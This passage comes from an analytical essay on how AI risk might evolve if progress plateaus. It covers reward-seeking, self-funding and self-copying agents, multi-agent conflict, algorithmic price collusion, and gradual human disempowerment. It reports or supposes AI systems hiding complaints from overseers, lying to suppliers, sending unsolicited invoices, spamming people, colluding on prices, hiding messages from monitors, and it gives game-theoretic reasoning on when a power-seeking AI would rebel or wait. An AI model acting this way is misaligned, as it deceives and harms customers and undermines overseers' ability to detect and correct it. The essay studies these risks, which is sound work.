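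Narrow training can also have broad effects. When Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. An agent trained on one job with a badly designed score might similarly learn to put the score ahead of the job. A reader of *Physics of RL* suggested rewarding models for staying on task as well as for results. That might help, if the grader can reliably recognise when a model has strayed.

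A narrow system can cause harm even without general motives. An airline's AI agent might have a habit of leaving complaints out of its reports, and that habit could still get its contract renewed. If the airline also started reading call transcripts, it would catch this agent at once. An agent that wanted to protect its contract, however, might respond by discouraging passengers from complaining.

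### Why tools become agents

Developers could try to avoid unwanted aims by building tools that only give answers and leave every action to people. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that economic pressure would make this arrangement unstable. Agents are faster and cheaper because they can act without waiting for a person. Gwern also expected them to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can choose what data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and when to look something up.

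Events have largely supported the prediction. According to a comment on *AGI isn't just a technology*, in June 2020 it took someone only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it act on its own. Language models later gained web browsers and the ability to run their own code because customers found these useful.

Scheduling illustrates the economic pressure to replace tools with agents. Suppose AI costs 5 cents per booking, and a person paid $30 an hour spends one minute approving each booking a tool makes. The tool costs 55 cents per booking, while an agent that needs no approval costs 5 cents. If the price of AI fell to 1 cent per booking during a plateau, the tool would cost 51 times as much as the agent, up from 11 times, because the person's wages would not have fallen.

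Approval is worth paying for when mistakes are expensive. If the person prevents a mistake in 1 booking out of 100, spending 50 cents on each approval is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than $50. Few mistakes in booking meetings cost that much, but mistakes in many medical decisions and large payments do. Laws that make companies liable for mistakes, or require a person to sign off on decisions, would keep more jobs with systems that work as tools. Other jobs only require an answer, as when a system reads an X-ray for a doctor.

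In an economic analysis, the research organisation RAND treats tools and agents as opposite extremes. The tools only assist people, while the agents work at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. Most purpose-built products would fall in between. An agent can act without approval and still have no aims beyond the next few minutes, so Gwern's argument doesn't establish that agents would seek influence. The more important step may come later, when a manager tired of delegating 200 separate bookings asks the agent to keep the whole department running smoothly for a year. Drexler's bounded services would avoid much of the danger, but customers would have a reason to keep loosening the bounds.

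### Motives on a plateau

If AI progress levelled off, developers would probably train new models less often, because more training would bring smaller gains. Reinforcement learning would then have fewer chances to create reward-seekers or make them more common. Researchers could also spend years studying the same weights and repeat tests such as Højmark's on each product built from them.

However, motives already in the weights would stay there, and selection would continue as customers renewed some agents and cancelled others. This selection could favour different motives from those that training favours. A system that wants to stay deployed has a reason to care whether its contract is renewed, while a pure reward-seeker has no obvious reason to care once nobody is scoring it. If some products wanted to stay deployed and worked harder than others to satisfy their customers, they would become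 more common.

Aims could also develop outside the weights, in the notes that many agents keep for later sessions. A note such as "renewal is in March, so avoid raising problems before then" could influence behaviour for years. Notes that help an agent keep its contract would survive along with the contract, and engineers might copy them to other customers' agents without examining each one.

Redwood Research raises a more speculative possibility. Suppose a system wants to stay deployed, has passed its inspections and receives no further training. It already has most of the influence it can get in the near future, so any slight interest in longer-term influence might count for more in its decisions, and it might take an opportunity it would once have ignored. During fast progress, developers would probably replace it within months, but on a plateau it might stay in place for years. Owners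 could reduce this risk by regularly clearing agents' notes and keeping their tasks short, though agents that forget their customers would be less useful.

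## Could AI systems pay for their own compute and copies?

An AI agent stays in use only if someone pays for its compute, and that is nearly always an owner who expects the agent to earn or save money. Users can also press a company to keep a system running, and an agent could in principle earn its own money and arrange its own copies. But so far, agents that run real businesses have mostly lost money.

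Owners' decisions account for by far the most selection, because owners choose between variants so often. Alder can try a new prompt for its airline agent one week and copy it to thousands of deployments the next. Owners may also keep running an unprofitable agent that they value for other reasons. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office in 2025. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how this led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. Two of those have been losing money, but they also produce research, and Andon Labs keeps paying for them.

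### When users want to keep a model

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a small group may have had a large effect.

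The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). A petition to save it passed 22,000 signatures (razomua.media, *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*), but OpenAI retired it on 13 February. Four days later, OpenAI also stopped offering software developers the version that ChatGPT had used (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*), though an older version remained available to them.

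The campaign may have had a more lasting effect on GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI said that feedback from these users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. So some of what people liked about GPT-4o probably spread to models with far more users, even though GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT.

None of this required GPT-4o to want to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Warmth or flattery can then help a model survive as a side effect. But this kind of loyalty seems rare. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day and thought only GPT-4o needed a special explanation.

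User demand would be a much stronger force if people could keep the model themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to release the weights. If OpenAI had done so, fans could have run copies at their own expense for as long as they liked. The petition also praised Anthropic for promising to preserve its models' weights, but preservation alone gives a model no influence, because a stored file has no users and makes no decisions.

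People who use an AI tutor or companion might campaign for it, though passengers are unlikely to do the same for Alder's refund agent. If AI progress levelled off, users would have years to grow attached to their tutor or companion, and its owner would find it harder to justify a replacement that was hardly any better.

### The budget of a self-funding agent

Suppose an agent that translates documents keeps its own earnings. It earns $45 a day, spends $40 on compute, and needs $150 to set up a copy. It saves $5 a day, so it can pay for a copy every 30 days. If rivals imitate it and its income falls to $41 a day, saving for a copy takes 150 days. If its income stays below $40, it uses up its savings and shuts down.

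If every copy did as well as the original, small differences in income would have an enormous effect on the number of agents:

| Daily income | Daily surplus | Days to pay for a copy | Agents after 360 days, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $5 | 30 | 4,096 |
| $43 | $3 | 50 | 128 |
| $41 | $1 | 150 | 4 |
| $39 | −$1 | never | none, once its savings run out |

In practice, the copies would compete with one another. If customers spend no more than $4,500 a day on this kind of translation, that spending can support only 112 agents earning just over $40 a day each. The population would reach that limit in about seven months, and the agents could then hardly afford any more copies.

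Self-funded copying would also be slower than copying by owners. Alder's self-promoting variant, with its 5% advantage, needed 94 cycles to reach half the population. That is less than two years if owners choose between variants every week, but nearly eight years if each cycle takes 30 days.

However, small savings matter more when margins are thin. Suppose the agent can save $1 a day by no longer checking its translations. If it earns $45 a day, the wait for a copy falls from 30 days to 25. If it earns $41, the wait falls from 150 days to 75. Competition could therefore slow the spread of self-funding agents while strengthening selection for agents that skip checks, at least where customers don't notice the mistakes.

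### Why a plateau would shrink the surplus

While AI improves quickly, an agent that uses the best model may have few serious rivals for a few months. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. The best Chinese models trail the best Western ones by about 111 days on this test, which gives a rough idea of how long such a lead lasts. If the Western models stopped improving and the Chinese ones kept to their trend, the gap would close in less than four months. Many agents could then offer the same service, and they would tend to undercut one another until their income barely covered their compute.

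Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports what happened when three models ran machines at the same location. These are their average bank balances at the end of the year:

| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

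All three made less when they had rivals. The averages come from only six solo runs and four shared games, so Claude's smaller drop could be due to chance.

Cheaper compute would help an agent only for a while. If the translation agent's compute bill fell from $40 to $20, its surplus would rise from $5 to $25, but its rivals' costs would fall too and they could cut their prices. If the plateau came from a chip shortage, the compute supplier could take the surplus by raising prices. A 12.5% increase on the $40 bill would use up the original $5.

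An agent could keep its surplus if it had something that rivals couldn't copy. It might have the only complete repair records for a city's lifts, a reputation built over ten years, or the only vending machine in a locked office building. A plateau would make such advantages last longer, because no rival could overcome them with a much better model. But these advantages usually belong to a company. An agent that left its owner would lose the reputation and access to the building, and it couldn't openly sell services based on stolen records.

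### Can AI agents run a business?

In simulation, the best models easily cover their running costs. GPT-6 Sol made about $38 a day on its own, after subtracting the initial $500 and the $104 it cost to run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended the year with a slightly higher balance ($15,515) but cost $810 to run. Both made far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page repeats this estimate.

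Andon Labs found that Astra, the most successful model, never lied, while Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. But an owner could run seven copies of Sol for the cost of one copy of Astra, and if each had its own location, together they would earn almost seven times as much. Selection for models that are cheap to run could therefore spread Sol's dishonesty along with its low running cost, even though dishonesty isn't necessary for making money.

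Real businesses have been much harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five businesses at the end of November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and that the agents had no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, and they made only 12 sales between them:

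| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss in 77 hours | How long $1,000 would last at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | 36 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | 16 days |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | 13 days |

Few human start-ups make a profit in 77 hours either, so this doesn't show that the businesses would have failed. Astra ranked first without selling anything because it spent so little. If agents had been eliminated when they went bankrupt, the one that had found the most customers would have gone long before the one that had found none. Selection in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market similarly favoured agents that lost money slowly.

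Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial with fewer rules. Seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers. Running the models cost about $2,800, or $133 a day for each agent, more than three times the translation agent's compute bill.

Some of the agents tried to make money in ways that harmed other people. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices, worth $12,350, to strangers who had not ordered anything. Qwen called this "a legitimate sales action" in its written reasoning. xAI's Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them so many emails that one complained publicly. The researchers stopped these agents and cancelled every invoice. A single invoice of average size, paid by mistake, would have covered nearly two days of an average agent's running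 costs. An unsupervised, self-funding agent could survive on such mistakes, and its copies would probably do the same.

Agents have also failed to turn a profit in longer trials, so a lack of time doesn't explain their results. Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. It arranged electricity, permits and supplier accounts, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by May Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. Andon Labs hoped that most of the spending was on setup. But in November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

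Luna, an agent based on Claude, has had similar trouble running a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months.

The shop inside Anthropic's offices did better. It lost money at first, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and stricter procedures mostly ended its loss-making weeks. The agent still needed a lot of human help, partly because employees kept talking it into bad deals. It also had something close to a captive market, since its customers worked in the building and enjoyed dealing with it. Mona and Luna had to attract strangers who could buy the same things elsewhere.

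Agents might earn more by selling their work than by running shops. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. If progress levelled off at this level, few agents could earn enough to pay for their own compute, although many would still be worth paying for as help for human staff.

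### Owners, accounts and compute

All of these agents also needed people to act for them legally, because an AI system can't own property or sign a binding contract in its own name. Banks generally have to know which person or company is behind an account. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease on Luna's shop. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Anthropic didn't let its shopkeeper pay for anything without human involvement.

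People are becoming more willing to let agents spend money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded goods on behalf of the company's staff. One agent was allowed to buy itself a gift for under $5, and offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that by December 2026, OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, could make purchases through accounts their users had connected. In both cases the money belonged to a person, who could withdraw permission.

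Some models have copied themselves in evaluations, and Müller and colleagues see self-copying as a possible route to the ecosystem scenario. But a copy has no influence unless it is running, which costs money every day. It could avoid this cost by using someone else's computers without permission, but only until the owner noticed.

Self-funded copying is more likely to come about through an owner who stops paying attention. Suppose someone sets up a company, tells an agent to reinvest its profits in more copies, and looks at the accounts once a year. The company would have a legal owner, a bank account and a contract for compute, but the agent would make all the decisions about copying. Andon Labs took a step towards this in September 2026, when it opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform where agents can run whole companies with access to banking, email and computing.

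The owner of such a company could still be liable for what its agents did, and the bank could freeze the company's account. If the agents used a closed model, its developer could also cut them off, but the developer of an open-weight model could not. The compute supplier could always stop the copies running on its machines, and would probably be the first to see their number rising. But it would earn $40 a day from each copy, so it would have little reason to ask who had ordered them.

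## Would the systems fight one another, cooperate or collude?

Specialised AI systems would probably fight, cooperate and collude, depending on their goals, who owned them and how often they dealt with one another. A plateau in AI progress would probably make open fights rarer, but would also make it easier for systems to cooperate at people's expense.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high.

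Miscoordination is the easiest problem to fix. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. A plateau should reduce such failures, because companies could agree on shared conventions and wouldn't keep replacing the systems that had learned them.

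### Conflict between obedient agents

Agents can come into conflict just by doing what their owners ask. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If thousands of assistants did this, hardly anyone could get a table. They also cite tests in which 15 language models managed shared resources, such as the fish in a lake. Even the best models avoided a collapse only 54% of the time. As in the hawk–dove game, whoever controls the resource can often prevent this with rules and penalties.

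Hammond and colleagues warn that selection may favour spite, aggression and deceit when people choose agents by comparing them with one another, because one agent's loss is then another's gain. Suppose an airline tries Alder's and Birch's agents for a month and keeps whichever resolves more calls. An agent could gain a lead of 10 by giving up 10 of its own calls to spoil 20 of its rival's, while the airline would lose 30 resolved calls. If the airline instead kept every agent that resolved at least 9,000 calls, an agent would gain nothing by sabotaging its rival.

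Agents may also learn bad habits from human writing, such as assuming that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss. Competition can teach them new skills. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents that played hide-and-seek against each other learned to use tools.

### Would weak systems rebel early?

A more dramatic conflict could break out if some systems wanted to take control from people. If other systems had incompatible goals, waiting to become strong enough to win, as AIs in takeover stories often do, would be dangerous because a stronger rival might appear and win first. A system that gains strength more slowly than its rivals might then do best to rebel immediately, even with little chance of success. People would see a series of failed rebellions and could tighten security.

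Suppose four such systems exist, and each has a 2% chance of overpowering people if it tries now. A system that succeeds must then defeat the other three. If all four are equally likely to win that fight, its overall chance is 0.5%. Suppose also that its chance of overpowering people grows by 50% a year. If the number of systems doubles every year, its overall chance falls to about 0.1% after five years, so it should act now. If the number grows by only 10% a year, its overall chance rises to about 2.4% over the same period, so it should wait.

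This argument fits systems with unlimited goals much better than systems with narrow ones. A system whose only goal is to read the current X-ray loses nothing when a rival appears. An agent whose goal is to keep its contract with one airline is threatened only by agents that might replace it, and criticising them is much safer than rebelling.

The argument also assumes that the system has little to lose. The agent that valued running a company honestly at 80 and seizing its accounts at 100 would need a chance of success above 80% to try seizing them. But if the owner plans to replace the agent next month, running the company honestly might be worth only 1 to it, and any chance above 1% would be enough. Systems with ambitions of their own are therefore most likely to rebel early when they expect to be replaced soon.

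If AI progress levelled off, owners would replace systems less often, and stronger rivals would rarely appear. An ambitious system could then wait with less risk, especially if its owners kept giving it wider permissions. There would be fewer fights, but also fewer early failures that could alert people to the danger. Christiano's worry about influence-seeking systems that behave well until people depend on them would then be more serious.

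Ambitious systems might also form an alliance against people. The alliance would be fragile if its members had incompatible goals, because each could gain by attacking the others first. Any member could also win people's trust by informing on the rest. But systems with modest goals could share the gains more easily, so they might cooperate for longer.

### Are copies of one model on the same side?

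Copies of the same model share interests only if they aim for the same outcome. For example, if training gives a model the goal of reducing flight delays worldwide, its copies can all work towards that. But if each copy's goal is to get its own contract renewed, two copies bidding for the same airline's contract are opponents, even though their motives are identical.

Different owners and prompts can also divide copies of the same model. The 5,000 copies that Alder starts during a storm all work for Alder and follow the same instructions, so they have little to fight about. A copy at Birch has the same weights but is instructed to win business for Birch. Months of notes about different customers could make the two companies' agents differ even more.

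It would be worrying if the agents shared an aim, held in the model's weights, that their prompts didn't override. If the underlying model were disposed to keep its own family of models in use, Alder's and Birch's agents might both recommend products built on that model, whatever their owners wanted. Hammond and colleagues add that systems derived from one model may predict one another more easily.

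### Cooperation through reputation

Agents with nothing in common can still cooperate if they know how others have behaved. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with models that are now outdated. Each population had 12 agents, all running on the same model and each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but a donor could see how much its partner had given the last time the partner was a donor.

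The richest half of the agents in each generation survived to the next. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, while populations of GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five runs. Populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash became only a little more cooperative.

Even Claude's agents failed to develop cooperation in two of their five runs. The first generation in those runs gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome. Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version in which agents could spend some of their own resources to take resources away from others. With this option, Claude's populations became richer, but Gemini's agents punished one another in 14% of encounters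 and ended up poorer.

Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. Some of the change may therefore have come from how Claude rewrites strategies, so these results don't prove that selection favoured generosity.

In a simple model of reputation, giving can be stable if q × b > c, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's record, b is the benefit to the receiver and c is the cost to the giver. In this game b is twice c, so q has to be above 50%. A plateau would help because agents would stay in use long enough to build a record. It would help less if a company could give a badly behaved agent a new name. The model also has a weakness, because agents that give to everyone do just as well as those that refuse to help cheats, and if agents that give to everyone become common, cheating becomes advantageous again.

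### Could AI systems merge?

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in 2019 that AI systems could cooperate more closely than people can, by merging. Two systems with different goals could build a successor that pursues a compromise between those goals, and hand it everything they control. They would then no longer need contracts or have to watch each other for cheating.

Two equally strong systems can both do better by merging than by fighting. Suppose they could fight over resources worth 100, and the fight would destroy 30. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 70, which is worth 35 on average. If they merged and gave their goals equal weight, each would in effect get 50.

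However, each system would have to check that the successor had the agreed goals, and nobody can yet do this reliably by inspecting a model's weights. Developers can already combine two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, but this doesn't guarantee a fair compromise between the models' aims, if they have any. A plateau would give researchers time to develop better ways to inspect goals. These would make merging easier, but people could also use them to find systems with dangerous aims.

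Alder's and Birch's agents also couldn't hand over their owners' customers and bank accounts. As long as owners keep control of these, merging AI systems would require merging companies, which regulators can block.

### When is price-fixing stable?

Sellers can keep prices high without a formal agreement if each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents set their fees every quarter. If both keep fees high, each company earns 10 a quarter. If one cuts its fee, it earns 18 that quarter. The other then cuts its own fee for good, and each earns 4 a quarter from then on.

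The discount factor, δ, is how much a seller values profit next quarter compared with the same profit now. At a δ of 0.9, a dollar next quarter is worth 90 cents today. Keeping fees high forever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10 ÷ (1 − δ). Cheating is worth 18 now plus 4 in every later quarter. High fees are therefore stable if

10 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so δ must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57.

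The threshold rises if sellers take longer to notice a price cut, or if there are more of them:

| Market | Lowest δ at which high fees are stable |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, who notice a cut after one quarter | 0.57 |
| Two sellers, who notice a cut after two quarters | 0.76 |
| Four sellers sharing the same total profits, who notice after one quarter | 0.81 |

A plateau raises δ because sellers can expect the market to last. If there is a 50% chance each quarter that a new model drives both agents out of business, δ can't be above 0.5, and high fees are unstable. If a plateau reduces that chance to 10%, δ can be as high as 0.9.

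Collusion is also easier to sustain when agents change prices often. A 50% chance of being driven out within a quarter is less than a 1% chance per day. If the agents set fees daily and could see each other's fees, the daily δ would be about 0.99, and an agent that undercut the others would earn extra profit for only one day. High prices could therefore be stable even during fast progress. A plateau would make more difference in markets with long contracts, such as those airlines sign.

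### Experiments with pricing agents

Language models can arrive at high prices without anyone telling them to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could communicate only through their prices. Their prices settled well above the competitive level. With one version of the prompt, they earned almost as much as a single monopolist would have. When the prompt mentioned that a cheaper product usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

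Concern about price wars in the agents' notes partly explained their high prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, so the problem persisted with a better model.

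One result seems to contradict the theory. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, and prices hardly changed. But that instruction doesn't say how much better, and a slightly impatient seller could still have a δ well above the threshold. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave agents based on DeepSeek-R1 clearly different time horizons, and patience then made a large difference:

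| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Apart from the jump with three sellers, this roughly matches the theory. It also suggests that this kind of collusion poses little risk in a market with many independent sellers.

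Rewriting AI agents' prompts to raise profit may make their collusion steadier. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two agents shared a prompt, and a language model studied their results and rewrote it over three rounds. Total profit didn't change significantly, but prices became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to its share of what a monopolist would earn. The rewritten prompts also worked in new markets. They included advice to keep price differences stable, although nobody had asked for collusion. Real rivals wouldn't normally share a prompt, but they might if they bought the same pricing product.

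Simpler pricing programs can raise prices even without threats when they keep facing the same rival. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) compared trial-and-error learning programs that kept the same rival with ones that switched between several. Keeping the same rival raised average profits by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Prices rose even when a program couldn't see its rival's prices and so couldn't punish a cut. The researchers also tested a few small language models. Some showed the effect in certain conditions and others didn't, so the effect may not carry over to modern agents.

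### Do shared models make collusion easier?

Sellers could find it easier to collude if their systems ran on only a few underlying models, because copies of one model may pick the same price and correctly predict how the others will respond. Copies might cooperate even if they interact only once. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning by which an agent facing a near-copy expects it to make the same choice and therefore cooperates.

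In the example with Alder and Birch, suppose a seller earns nothing in a quarter when it keeps its fee high and the other cuts. If s is the chance that both agents make the same choice, a high fee brings 10s on average and a low one brings 4s + 18(1 − s), so the high fee is better if s is above 75%. This holds without any threat or later meeting. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but an agent that accepted it could keep prices high either way.

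The choice of model seems to matter more than whether sellers use the same one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four developers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, whose prices drifted so high that customers left. Mixing two models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Only the market with one seller using each of the four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

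So if most sellers used one model, that model's tendencies would largely determine how much customers paid. Its developer could make the whole market more competitive by updating the model, but could also accidentally make it less so.

Lee's results also suggest that selection could undermine collusion. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to lead prices upwards, but it earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which charged slightly less and took its customers. If companies copied whichever agent earned most, DeepSeek would spread, and a market with only DeepSeek agents was much more competitive. But if a single vendor supplied every seller and tuned its agents for their combined profit, selection would favour collusion.

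### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to fix prices, but two sellers that watch each other and independently keep prices high often break no law. This gap in the law matters more if AI agents can collude without their owners' knowledge. Fish and colleagues point out that a shopkeeper might ask a chatbot whether it would collude, receive a firm no, and still end up charging collusive prices.

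*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates such behaviour because people find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents don't have the same difficulty. It proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions. Keppo's result with five sellers suggests that collusion can still be difficult for AI, so certification would be most useful in markets with few sellers.

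A certification test would have to measure prices as well as look for threats of punishment, because a test for punishment alone would miss many cases in which prices stay high. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that learned punishments made undercutting unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. In the others, high prices could persist because a seller had very little to gain by cutting them.

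Authorities can already prosecute companies that use software to carry out an agreement. They can also act when rivals pool private data through a common supplier, as the US Justice Department did in its case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should also consider whether a deal would give rival pricing agents the same objectives.

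Messages between agents could provide evidence of an agreement. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which agents contacted one another to collude. Companies could record such messages, though courts might still have to decide whether an agreement between two agents counts as one between their owners.

### Is rivalry a safeguard?

People would keep the most influence if agents cooperated openly, under rules that people could change, while still competing for customers' approval. Open conflict would be worse, because it wastes resources and can harm bystanders, but people would at least notice it. People could lose more influence through collusion in the long run, because they might not know they had lost any.

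Some plans for controlling AI rely on rivalry between systems, for instance by having one check another's work. These plans fail if the systems collude. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and passed them to another model undetected 26% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, so the more capable model seemed to be better at it.

Rivals might also stay silent about each other's faults without exchanging any messages. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents each know that the other hides complaints from airlines. If both stay silent, each company earns 10 a quarter. If Alder's agent exposes Birch's, Alder earns 18 that quarter, but Birch's agent then exposes Alder's, and both companies earn 4 a quarter afterwards. The payoffs are the same as in the price-fixing example, so silence is stable if δ is at least 0.57.

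Competition authorities break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess or inform, and customers can make silence less stable in the same way. If airlines paid a reward worth 6 to the first company whose agent reported a hidden fault, Alder would earn 24 instead of 18 by exposing Birch, and the threshold for δ would rise to 0.7. But δ might be 0.9 on a plateau, and the reward would then have to be worth more than 46 to make exposure the better choice. Regular checks by people or by an unrelated system might well be cheaper.

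## Could people lose influence even if no AI system seeks it?

People could lose a lot of influence by delegating decisions to AI systems, because each delegation can save money even if nobody wants the combined result. This could happen even if no system sought power or broke any rules. How long the loss lasted would depend mainly on whether people still owned what the systems earned and could take decisions back.

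### Why delegation spreads

Suppose an airline spends $30,000 a year on staff who approve an agent's changes to its routes, and they catch mistakes that would have cost $40,000. The approvals are worth paying for. Then the airline lets another agent set fares. The route staff come to know less about how passengers respond to prices, so they catch only half as many mistakes, which saves $20,000. The approvals now cost more than they save, so the airline stops them and leaves routes to the first agent, although that agent is no better than before.

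Software companies have already delegated a lot of work to AI. Estep (2026) reports in *Instrumental succession* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers there now mostly direct and review the work. Estep argues more broadly that AI companies do for their systems what theorists of instrumental convergence expected AI to do for itself. They protect the systems from attack, buy chips for them and keep improving them. As they hand these tasks to the AI as well, control passes to it without the AI seizing power. Estep compares this to a self-driving car that learns from a human driver until the driver's own controls stop working.

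But companies also protect and improve their factories, and the factories gain no influence from it. An AI can also write most of the code without deciding what the code is for. Estep's argument is more convincing for decisions about the AI itself, such as how much compute it gets and when to replace it. If AI progress levelled off, owners would have fewer improvements to make, but they would still need to protect their systems and buy compute, and could delegate both.

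### Getting what people measure

Automated institutions could also meet all their targets while drifting away from what people want. The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that aren't. Trial and error can find a good way to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is clear and comes quickly, but not a good way to help that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try far more strategies than people can.

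Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 80% of them, so the police record 800. The city buys software that recommends ways to lower that figure. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and bring the figure down to 720. A more awkward online reporting form would cut the reporting rate to 70% and bring the figure down to 700, without preventing any burglaries. Software that tried both would recommend the form.

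The city could correct this by surveying residents about burglaries every year. Christiano thinks such fixes will work for a while. But as institutions became more complex, people would need trial and error to find the fixes too, and would have to judge them by some other simple measure. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

Police forces and schools distorted their figures long before AI, and societies mostly coped. The worry therefore depends on AI finding ways to distort figures faster than people can correct for them. Christiano says the problem is worse when progress is fast, so a plateau would help auditors catch up, though AI could still try more tricks than they could check.

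### Companies that nobody steers

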